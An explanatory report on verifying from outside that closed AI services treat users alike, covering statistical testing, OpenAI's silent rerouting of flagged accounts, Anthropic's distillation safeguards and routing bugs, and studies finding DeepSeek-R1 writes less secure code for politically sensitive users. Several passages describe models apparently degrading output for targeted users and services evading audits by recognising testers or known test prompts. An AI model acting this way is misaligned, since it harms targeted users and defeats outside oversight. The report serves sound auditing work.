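# How outsiders could verify that a closed AI model does not treat users differently

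## What it would mean for a model to treat all users alike

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that build the most capable models mostly keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on their own servers. They sell the answers through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The company that runs the model and answers the requests is the provider. Everyone else has black-box access, which means they can only send requests and read answers.

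The provider of a closed model can answer the same request differently depending on who sends it, which is called user-conditional behavior. Some of these differences are public and unremarkable. A provider may announce an age limit or a restriction required by one region's law, and an announced difference like this is called a declared condition. The worry is about undeclared differences, such as worse code for a competitor's engineers, a political answer that changes with the asker's country, or bad advice for one particular person. A tester, meaning an outsider who sends requests to find out how the service behaves, sees only the answers to their own requests.

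### The path of a request

Suppose someone using a chat app asks for help with a tax form. Before any model receives the question, the service checks whose account it is, which plan it has, and which features are switched on. A routing step then decides which model or server will handle the request. This decision can depend on who the user is, as when OpenAI reroutes flagged accounts. Next, the service assembles the text that the model will receive. It starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider or an app developer that the user usually never sees, then adds any stored memory of earlier conversations, and then the question. A provider could insert an extra line into this text for only some users.

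The weights then process this text under settings that the provider also picks, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the answer. Training can produce weights that respond differently when the text mentions a certain country or employer. The model may also call tools such as web search while answering. Finally, an output filter can block or replace the answer, and it can be stricter for some accounts than for others.

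*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from outside and divided this path into nine layers. The researchers could hold several layers fixed, including the prompt's wording, the subscription plan and the visible personalization settings. They could imitate others by copying leaked or published system prompts into the API. They could not observe the serving infrastructure, the exact identity of the weights, or any hidden routing or assignment of accounts to product experiments.

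The layers around the weights matter a good deal. Across nine benchmarks, the same prompts scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app. The widest accuracy gap on a standard ability test was on a set of pronoun puzzles, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% through the app. Adding the system prompts hardly changed the average gap. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. Neither result shows unequal treatment of users, and some of the gap may come from different weights behind the same product name. But both results make API tests weak evidence about the app.

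### Signals outside the text and inside it

An identity signal is any information the service receives about who the user is. Some signals arrive outside the text of the request, such as the account number, IP address, payment card and browser fingerprint. Others are in the text itself, such as a stated identity ("I am a nurse in Lagos"), the language, the dialect or the writing style.

An account number can change what the weights produce only if someone has built an earlier step that turns it into text or uses it to choose other weights or settings. A signal already in the text, such as dialect, needs no such step, because a model can learn from its training data to serve one dialect worse than another. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) proposes a way to measure this from outside, using software that rewrites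 requests into different dialects of English. It also discusses the objection that generated dialect is a poor stand-in for the people who speak it.

Signals inside the text are also easier to test than signals outside it. A tester can vary a signal inside the text by editing a sentence, and can run thousands of paired tests (the same request sent twice with only the identity signal changed) from a single account. Varying a signal outside the text requires another account, payment card or connection.

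Stored memory is a borderline case, because the service finds it by account and then inserts it as text. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste identical prompts into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those from repeated API calls that carried no history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time for the real users. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. The paper attributes the difference to personalization, which is plausible, but the design cannot separate the effect of memory from the effects of other differences between the app and the API.

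### The claim under test

Write P(y | x, u) for the probability that the service returns answer y when user u sends request x. Fix the set of users and the set of requests in scope. The service treats users alike, within a tolerance ε, if for every request x and every two users u and v in scope

D( P(· | x, u), P(· | x, v) ) ≤ ε,

except where u and v differ in a declared condition that covers x. Here D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. A common choice is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers. With ε = 0.02, no type of answer, whether a refusal or a wrong dosage or a plug for some product, may be more than two percentage points likelier for one user than for another.

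*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts a related claim in the same form, that the distribution of answers from an API equals the distribution from the model the provider advertises. Either claim can be true when the other is false. A provider could treat all its users alike while secretly serving everyone a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It could also serve everyone the advertised weights but treat a few users differently by adding a hostile system prompt.

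No real service would pass a test of exact equality, so the test needs a tolerance. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* includes one in its definition of compliance, under which a system complies when some measured quantity does not exceed an allowed margin. One of the paper's examples compares the average outcomes of two groups. Another, individual fairness, requires similar outputs for any two similar people. Group averages are much easier to estimate, but they barely reflect targeting. If a service sabotages one person in 10,000, the averages for men and women, or for Germans and Brazilians, will barely move. The definition above is an individual one, based on the worst case over all pairs of users. This fits the concern about targeting but makes the claim very hard to establish by sampling.

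It also leaves two matters to judgment. The first is which property of the response should stay the same across users, such as whether the code is secure or whether the model refuses. The tester has to choose one because, when the identity signal is inside the text, changing the user changes the request. A question in French should get an answer in French, and a nurse may reasonably get a more technical reply than a schoolchild. The second is how specific a declared condition must be. "We personalize answers" would excuse almost any difference, so a tester needs a declaration that states who gets different treatment, on which requests, and what changes.

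### Why the claim concerns distributions

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the service draws one at random, so asking the same question twice produces different wording. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, a setting that should prevent this by making the service always take the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers from an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

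Identical requests can get different answers because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and the texts differ from that point on. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a benchmark workload took 42 seconds, compared with 26 on the standard setup. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes experiments that sent every request alone and still found divergence when the server reused stored work from an earlier request. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random-number generator controls the random draw but does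 not remove these numerical effects.

Two screenshots with different answers prove very little about whether a model treats users differently. If one account gets 12 refusals in 100 tries and another gets 5, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. A tester has to collect many answers from each account and apply a two-sample test, which checks statistically whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

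### Mistakes, undisclosed policies and concealment

How far a clean result reaches depends on what sort of provider is on the other end.

Some providers treat users differently by mistake. A server in one region runs last month's version, or an experiment that should have ended in June is still running in October. The provider neither intends nor hides the difference, and will probably thank a tester who reports it. Honest providers can also attract false suspicion. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies for detecting swapped models, starts from the fact that honest hosts of the same open model choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. If two accounts happen to reach differently configured servers, the provider could appear to be treating them differently on purpose.

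A provider with an undisclosed policy has decided to treat some users differently, perhaps for commercial, legal or security reasons, and has not said so. It takes no steps against testers, so the policy will show whenever an affected user sends a request that it covers. The tester has to find a combination of user and request to which the policy applies.

A provider may also actively hide the difference. Cai and colleagues list the tactics available to a company that swaps models, and these apply with little change to one that discriminates by user. The company can match incoming prompts against known test questions and treat those properly. It can mistreat only a fraction of requests, and shrink that fraction when the traffic starts to resemble an audit. It can withdraw extra data, such as token probabilities, that the more sensitive tests rely on. A company that discriminates by user can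 also exempt the accounts and addresses of known testers, which is simpler because it doesn't have to inspect the questions.

When an auditor tests a commercial AI service, the auditor's identity is one of the inputs, so the service can respond differently to the auditor than to other users. The test measures P(y | x, tester), and applying the result to other users requires an assumption about the provider. Cen and Alur count it as an advantage of auditing AI that a model, unlike a human hiring manager, cannot change its behavior for the auditor. That is true of a fixed function that the auditor queries directly, but not of a commercial service.

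### False alarms and power

A test based on samples can flag a service that treats users alike, or it can miss a real difference. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of the first error. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Power depends on that size, so a test with excellent power to detect a twenty-point gap may have almost no power to detect a one-point gap.

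A test's false-alarm rate should be reported alongside its power, the probability that it detects a real difference, because a test that never flags anything has a perfect false-alarm rate. On 26 endpoints (provider addresses for a model) that appeared honest, *API-TAIL* kept false alarms at or below 6.9%. With 200 requests and a provider that diverts 10% of traffic to another model, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Its power was zero in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help, so a clean result in that setting would not have been evidence that the provider was honest.

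A test by Wang, Baumann and colleagues shows how a comparison between accounts can have too little statistical power to detect small differences. They put 200 questions on social bias to three ChatGPT accounts on the same plan, three times each. The accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the paper rightly claims only that it found no large or reliable effect. A rough calculation, treating the 600 answers per account as independent, suggests that if two accounts at this level of accuracy were compared, a true gap of three points would reach significance only about half the time, and a gap of one point about one time in ten.

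Testing more widely makes false alarms more likely again. At the usual 5% threshold, a tester who compares 20 pairs of accounts has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent. Statistical corrections can reduce this risk, but they also reduce the test's power to detect real differences.

Cen and Alur point out that if an audit presumes compliance, the provider passes whenever the tester fails to gather enough evidence, so it has no incentive to supply any. If the audit presumes noncompliance, the provider has to produce evidence strong enough to overturn that presumption. Nearly every outside test of a chatbot so far has presumed compliance. A finding of "no difference" in such a test means that the tester failed to reject the presumption, which falls well short of showing that users get equal treatment.

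### The limit on proving an absence

If a tester runs n independent random trials, would recognize unequal treatment whenever it appeared, and finds none, the result still only puts an upper limit on how often it occurs. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. After 300 clean trials, for example, the limit is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n formula to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in series of more than 30 patients.

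A 1% ceiling may be useful for random faults, but it does little to rule out targeting. If a provider singles out one account in 10,000, the probability that 300 randomly chosen accounts include a targeted one is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, all 300 accounts get normal treatment, and the tester correctly finds nothing. To have a 95% chance of including at least one targeted account, the tester would need about 30,000 accounts.

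The bound also applies separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. If only 10 of the 300 accounts belong to users in one country, clean results from those 10 can't rule out mistreatment of up to 26% of users there.

These figures still overstate the chance of detection, because they assume that testing a targeted account always reveals the different treatment. Suppose that only one request in 100 triggers that treatment, and that the tester sends 20 random requests from each account. The tester then has an 18% chance of detecting it on a targeted account, and the chance of detecting it on any account in the whole test falls from 3% to about 0.5%.

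Every tester therefore has to try the right user with the right request and avoid being recognized as a tester. The accounts in the Stanford audit show how hard the second part is. They were new and anonymous, shared one network, and sent benchmark questions through automated browsers, at a pace the researchers capped partly to avoid setting off bot detection. A random sample of ChatGPT's users would not look like that, so the 3/n bound, which assumes random trials, would not carry over from such accounts to ordinary ones. Testing more users and more requests also makes it harder to avoid recognition, because it produces more of the kind of traffic that identifies a tester.

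A tester who can guess which group a provider might target, and on which topic, can reduce the first difficulty by running all 300 trials there. Engineering can also help avoid both difficulties. A service that never receives the user's identity cannot vary its answers by account, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to work this way. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, can give outsiders evidence about the program.

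## OpenAI's rerouting of flagged accounts

In February 2026 OpenAI began answering some programmers' requests with a weaker model than the one they had chosen. Whether a user was switched depended partly on the account's earlier requests. OpenAI had disclosed the practice in outline, but at least one customer discovered the switch by reading log files.

### The switch from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2

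GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. That level covers models that could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI explained in the model's system card, a safety report, that it could not rule out this ability because the model had passed its thresholds on three hacking evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and described its safeguards as precautionary.

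In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI argues for considering the user as well as the request. Someone who maintains a piece of code and someone who wants to attack it often use the same words to ask for its vulnerabilities, so a rule strict enough to stop the attacker would also stop the maintainer. OpenAI therefore asked people who do high-risk security work to prove who they are. If this argument is right, treating all users identically is the wrong goal for this kind of request.

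A fast classifier picked out traffic related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorted it by risk. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 and to keep a running tally of risk for each account, with strikes and expert review. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for Codex users, people who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining the Trusted Access program, which involved verifying their identity. OpenAI conceded that the program would not suit everyone and said it planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases."

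A request-level check treats any two users who send the same request x the same way, whereas an account-level check makes the answer depend on the user u. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, that after repeated flags OpenAI rerouted all of an account's requests, so even a question about button colors would go to the weaker model.

### False positives

OpenAI expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and warned that the monitors would sometimes flag harmless work. In an evaluation reported in its system card, 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers that the second monitor flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI built the evaluation from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and from borderline cases, so the error rate in everyday use could be quite different. But the company also said that it had accepted more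 false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when high-risk requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is high-risk, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In 100,000 requests, it will flag 90 high-risk ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of its flags will be mistakes.

Those mistakes are unlikely to affect all users equally. Vaughan lists common triggers that developers reported on GitHub, the code-sharing site, including login code, network protocols and the handling of browser cookies. People who work on such things every day will be flagged repeatedly, and repeated flags led to account-level restrictions. The reports from February to April 2026 include one from a user who was reorganizing an ordinary interface and another from a competitor in a machine-learning contest. They establish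 that false positives occurred, but outsiders can't calculate a rate from them, because only OpenAI knows how many accounts it flagged and how many of those it later cleared.

### What users could see

OpenAI's launch announcement warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations," which could mean a refusal, a delay or a change of model. The system card did mention routing to a less capable model. Users could not learn from either document whether they were being rerouted, and OpenAI started rerouting before it started notifying them. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a company message about its plan to add notifications throughout Codex. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, a test version of the command-line tool already had the notice, and the company promised to add it to all other versions within days.

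On February 12, a subscriber to the expensive Pro plan reported the rerouting in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News. The subscriber said Codex had worked normally since the morning, then suddenly became slower and felt different. After switching on detailed logging, the subscriber found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a completed response. The subscriber added that the rerouting later came back even though the account had passed identity verification.

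This log entry is strong evidence, because OpenAI had no reason to report a weaker model than the one it used. An entry with the expected model name would have been much weaker evidence. OpenAI's servers fill in that name, so it would only have been the company's own statement that it used the right model.

### Later checks and access tiers

By early June 2026 OpenAI had retired both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, and users complained about it in a thread on its developer forum. For the next generation, GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a more open procedure on its help site. When a request needs an extra safety check, the user sees a message and can either wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promised that this procedure would not switch models silently.

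The checks still depend on the account. If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems judge risky, the checks can run on every request it then sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI also planned to let activity in Codex affect requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The restriction is temporary, but new risky activity extends it, and OpenAI gives no fixed duration.

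Testing can therefore change the treatment it is meant to measure. Someone who uses two accounts to compare answers to security questions builds up a record of recent security questions on both. If one account crosses OpenAI's threshold first, the two will start to get different treatment partway through the test, for a reason unrelated to the identities being compared. Sending harmless control questions throughout and recording every delay and notice would at least help show when such a change happened.

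In August 2026 OpenAI divided approved security workers into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual system-level filters on security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra security training that refuses less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how large the difference is on an internal set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

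| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, because Sol's own training leads it to refuse these requests. Blue presumably matters more for routine defensive work, where Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from all the leading models. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a stronger model, also offered through Daybreak.

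Approval itself creates unequal treatment. In August OpenAI apologized for a technical error in its verification process. After the error, it had removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts and asked people to reapply. Applicants who fail verification cannot retry or appeal. OpenAI may also block approved customers' requests or send them to a fallback model.

An app developer using OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each end user to its requests. If it does not, and suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization's access to its cybersecurity models, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. An innocent customer of the app would then lose access because of what another customer typed.

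### Anthropic's planned safeguards against distillation

OpenAI at least named the replacement model. In the same month, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced a measure but gave far less detail about it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

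Anthropic said it acted because distillation lets competitors acquire abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. It also said that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that distillation undermines American export controls, which Anthropic supports. Its responses included better detection, shared intelligence and stricter verification. The company was also developing product, API and model safeguards "to reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation," which it said would not degrade the service for legitimate customers.

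Anthropic did not say what would change in an answer, or whether the change would apply to everyone or only to suspected accounts. The safeguard would be user-conditional if it gave suspected accounts less informative answers, but not if it hid part of the model's reasoning from all users. Anthropic also did not say whether it would notify affected customers, how they could appeal, or how often it expected to suspect the wrong people. An obvious reason to withhold these details is that a distiller who knows that answers have changed can discard them or open new accounts. But a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without an explanation.

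Some legitimate customers face that risk because distillation looks much like ordinary bulk use. In Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which the company acknowledges may seem harmless on its own. The attack becomes apparent when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The totals average roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy developer could easily match. A business that runs one template over thousands of documents shows some of the same patterns, as does a researcher who sends a fixed set of questions from many accounts to find out whether Claude treats users differently. The announcement does not show that Anthropic has given anyone worse answers, but because of it, outsiders can no longer assume that a provider would respond to a suspicious account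 only by blocking it or telling its user what had changed.

### Anthropic's routing faults in 2025

A company can also treat users unequally without intending to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first, introduced on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

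The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had one bad answer and others had a long run of them. Stickiness also weakens an outside test that sends many messages in one conversation. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a tester who opened 100 separate conversations would have had about a 55% chance of hitting a wrong server at least once. With 100 messages in a single conversation that never changed servers, the chance would have been 0.8%.

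The share of misrouted requests depended even more on how a customer reached Claude. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A tester using Google's service would have needed at least 750,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

Users began complaining about the problem in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from its usual feedback. It opened an investigation only when they grew more frequent late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on September 4. On September 12, it announced in a public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It said it never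 reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail makes the explanation credible, though nearly all the evidence for it comes from inside the company.

### The search for undeclared conditions

OpenAI's service plainly does not treat all users alike, and OpenAI has published much of the evidence. Anthropic declares an even blunter condition by not selling access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so ownership matters as well as location. Stored memory also changes answers by design. Outsiders could more realistically verify that a service treats users differently only in the ways it has declared.

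If a tester finds that one account consistently gets worse code than another, OpenAI can reply that the first account's recent activity triggered a safety measure. The tester cannot check this because the thresholds for triggering the measure are secret. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep some details of its safeguards private, since attackers could use them, but it could still show each customer a dated record of the restrictions on their own account. A tester could then exclude the affected answers and see whether any difference remained.

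A model's name is not enough to show whether a user is being treated differently. API customers with Daybreak Blue use the general model's name, "gpt-5.6-sol," although OpenAI has removed the system-level filters for them. OpenAI also lets some shorthand names point to different models depending on a customer's approval. In *Three possible bugs*, another post on the company's forum, a subscriber complained that they couldn't tell which model was really behind GPT-5.6 Sol. A log with the right name on every line would not have settled this, because the name is the provider's own statement about what it ran. Checking that statement requires independent evidence, such as a statistical comparison of the answers.

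## CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek with stated identities

Outsiders can get independent evidence by consistency probing, or running many paired tests that change only the stated description of the user. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike did this on a large scale with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned people or places that are politically sensitive in China.

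### The November 2025 test

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks from 10 areas, including databases, web development and cryptography. Every system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Some versions added a type of organization, a location or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, which produced 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all.

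A second language model, the judge, graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human analyst graded 85 of the answers on the same scale, and against those grades the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Random grading errors would usually make a real difference between settings look smaller. But a judge that rated code less secure whenever it contained the word "Uyghur" would create a difference where none existed. The 85 checks are too few to rule this out, at less than one per setting, and CrowdStrike does not mention hiding the context from the judge.

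R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%".

R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Western models almost always complied. R1 shows its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could see it draft a detailed plan and then refuse in one line. They ran the raw weights themselves, without DeepSeek's app or API, so an external filter could not have caused the refusals. The gap in refusal rates between R1 and the Western models is the study's firmest result because it is far too large to be chance.

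The refusals complicate the comparison of code quality. If R1 mostly refused the easier tasks, the code it wrote for Falun Gong would look worse even if the name had no effect on quality. CrowdStrike does not explain how it allowed for this.

For comparison, CrowdStrike reported on two open models from Western companies, a 70-billion-parameter model that does not reason before answering and a 120-billion-parameter model that does. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives one Western model's rate of vulnerable code without the added contexts as 16%, which is not much lower than R1's. CrowdStrike did not publish the Western models' rates with those contexts. If their code also got worse for industrial control systems in Tibet, the cause would probably have little to do with Chinese politics.

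### The September 2025 report

The Washington Post had reported results from CrowdStrike's research two months earlier. According to *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* in Tom's Hardware, 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong.

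The Islamic State result is the most dramatic but the least informative about Chinese politics. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* points out that Western systems also refuse requests connected with terrorism. A developer in any country might train a model to be unhelpful to the group.

Neither of these accounts names the version of DeepSeek that CrowdStrike used in September. In November, CrowdStrike said it had tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1, and that a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed similar and often stronger biases. The September figures probably came from R1 too. CrowdStrike (2025) discussed the R1 project in a podcast recorded at its Fal.Con conference that September, and both reports give the same 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong. If so, the two reports describe the same research, and the second does not replicate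 the first.

CrowdStrike's Tibet comparison, 27.2% against 19%, changes both the type of organization and the location. If the September figure of 22.8% is R1's rate for an industrial control system with no location, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points. With 250 answers on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 4.4 points about one time in four.

Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking an especially bad case, because the company gave a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to "significantly less secure code". It may have combined all the settings that mention Tibet, which would be a much stronger test. The published list of contexts suggests there were about 12 such settings, or 3,000 answers, enough to detect a rise of roughly three percentage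 points. But CrowdStrike didn't publish the combined rates or name the statistical test, so outsiders can't check this.

### How many answers the comparison needs

To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, a tester needs roughly this many independent answers in each setting:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate and z₂ on the power. For the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. With p₁ = 0.19 and p₂ = 0.272, the formula gives about 410 answers per setting. CrowdStrike collected 250, for a power of about 59%.

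That calculation assumes a single comparison. CrowdStrike had 120 settings to compare with the plain prompt, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, about six would look significant even if R1 ignored the context. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 120. This raises z₁ to 3.53 and the required sample to about 1,000 answers per setting, or 121,000 in total. With 250 answers per setting, the corrected test has only about 9% power.

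The Tibet result corresponds to 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, against 47 or 48 for the plain prompt. A simple test gives p ≈ 0.03, which would be significant for one planned comparison but is far above the corrected threshold of 0.0004. Even if R1's true rate were 19% in all 120 settings, the highest observed rate would typically be about 25% by chance.

The effect may still be real, but the published Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own, and it probably overstates the effect if CrowdStrike chose it because it was high. A design that needs fewer requests would use the first 30,250 answers to find the most suspicious setting and then test only that setting on fresh answers. The second round would take about 820 requests, half with the context and half without, and would not need a correction for the other 119 settings.

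Finding no difference with CrowdStrike's design would also have been only limited evidence that none existed. With 250 answers per setting, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 19% only if the true rate rises to at least about 30%, or about 36% after the correction.

### Pairing answers by task

The figures above treat the 250 answers in each setting as unrelated, but those answers include five for each of 50 tasks. Some tasks, such as storing credit card details, give a model many more chances to make a mistake than others. Because every setting used the same 50 tasks, a tester can cancel out the effect of task difficulty by subtracting each task's share of vulnerable answers under the plain prompt from its share under the Tibet prompt, then averaging the 50 differences.

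How much pairing helps depends on how much the tasks differ. If half the variation in the grades comes from the tasks, and mentioning Tibet raises the risk by about the same amount on all of them, pairing raises the power from 59% to about 87% for a single comparison, and from 9% to about a third after the correction.

Repeated runs are less useful for learning about coding in general. If R1 always made the same mistake on one task, running it five times would reveal no more than running it once. To account for this, a standard formula divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from the tasks. With five runs and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 250 answers measure R1's overall error rate about as precisely as one answer to each of 83 different tasks. Running 250 different tasks once each would have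 given a better sample.

In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) show that the choice of test can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. They gave nine coding tasks to seven models, including R1, with and without a stated industry such as defense or nuclear power. Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written without a stated industry and 11.4% of those written with one. The difference was not significant in a test that ignored which task each program was written for (p = 0.24), but it was in a test that compared programs within each task (p = 0.044).

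The significant result still doesn't show that naming an industry makes code safer. Nearly all of the improvement came from two tasks in which the researchers had changed more than the industry. The industry version of one task asked for a program that could load several file formats instead of one, and the industry version of the other changed the program's inputs. When the researchers changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2%, statistically indistinguishable from 14.0%. E-commerce and online education, which they included as placebos, had about the same rate as critical industries. No single industry stood out, but the study could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points per industry, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet.

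### Deliberate design or side effect

If the effect is real, DeepSeek might have trained R1 to give worse code to China's opponents, which would be sabotage. The Washington Post also considered more innocent causes: R1's training data may have included less good code connected with Tibet than with the United States, or DeepSeek may have worked harder on quality for American customers.

CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to settle the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It favored political training as the explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply might teach it to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with bad things. The model might then behave badly in general when those words appear. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow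 subject causes bad behavior on unrelated ones.

A rise of eight points would be weak sabotage, and open refusals would draw attention to it. But a careful saboteur might want an effect small enough to pass for ordinary error. Under both explanations, the same words would lead to worse code, so more prompts of the same kind would not show which is right. Settling that would take evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1, such as its training data or its instructions to the people who graded answers. Some readers concluded anyway that the effect was deliberate. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security."

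*What's in America's Code?*, published in 2026 by the American defense contractor Booz Allen, reports similar results for newer models. Three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while the fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no such change. To test whether refusals were specific to China, the study wrote each sensitive task in two versions, one about China and one about Russia. If a model refuses only the version about China, a general avoidance of military or government work can't explain the refusal. But because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, so its comparisons of code quality have the same selection problem as CrowdStrike's.

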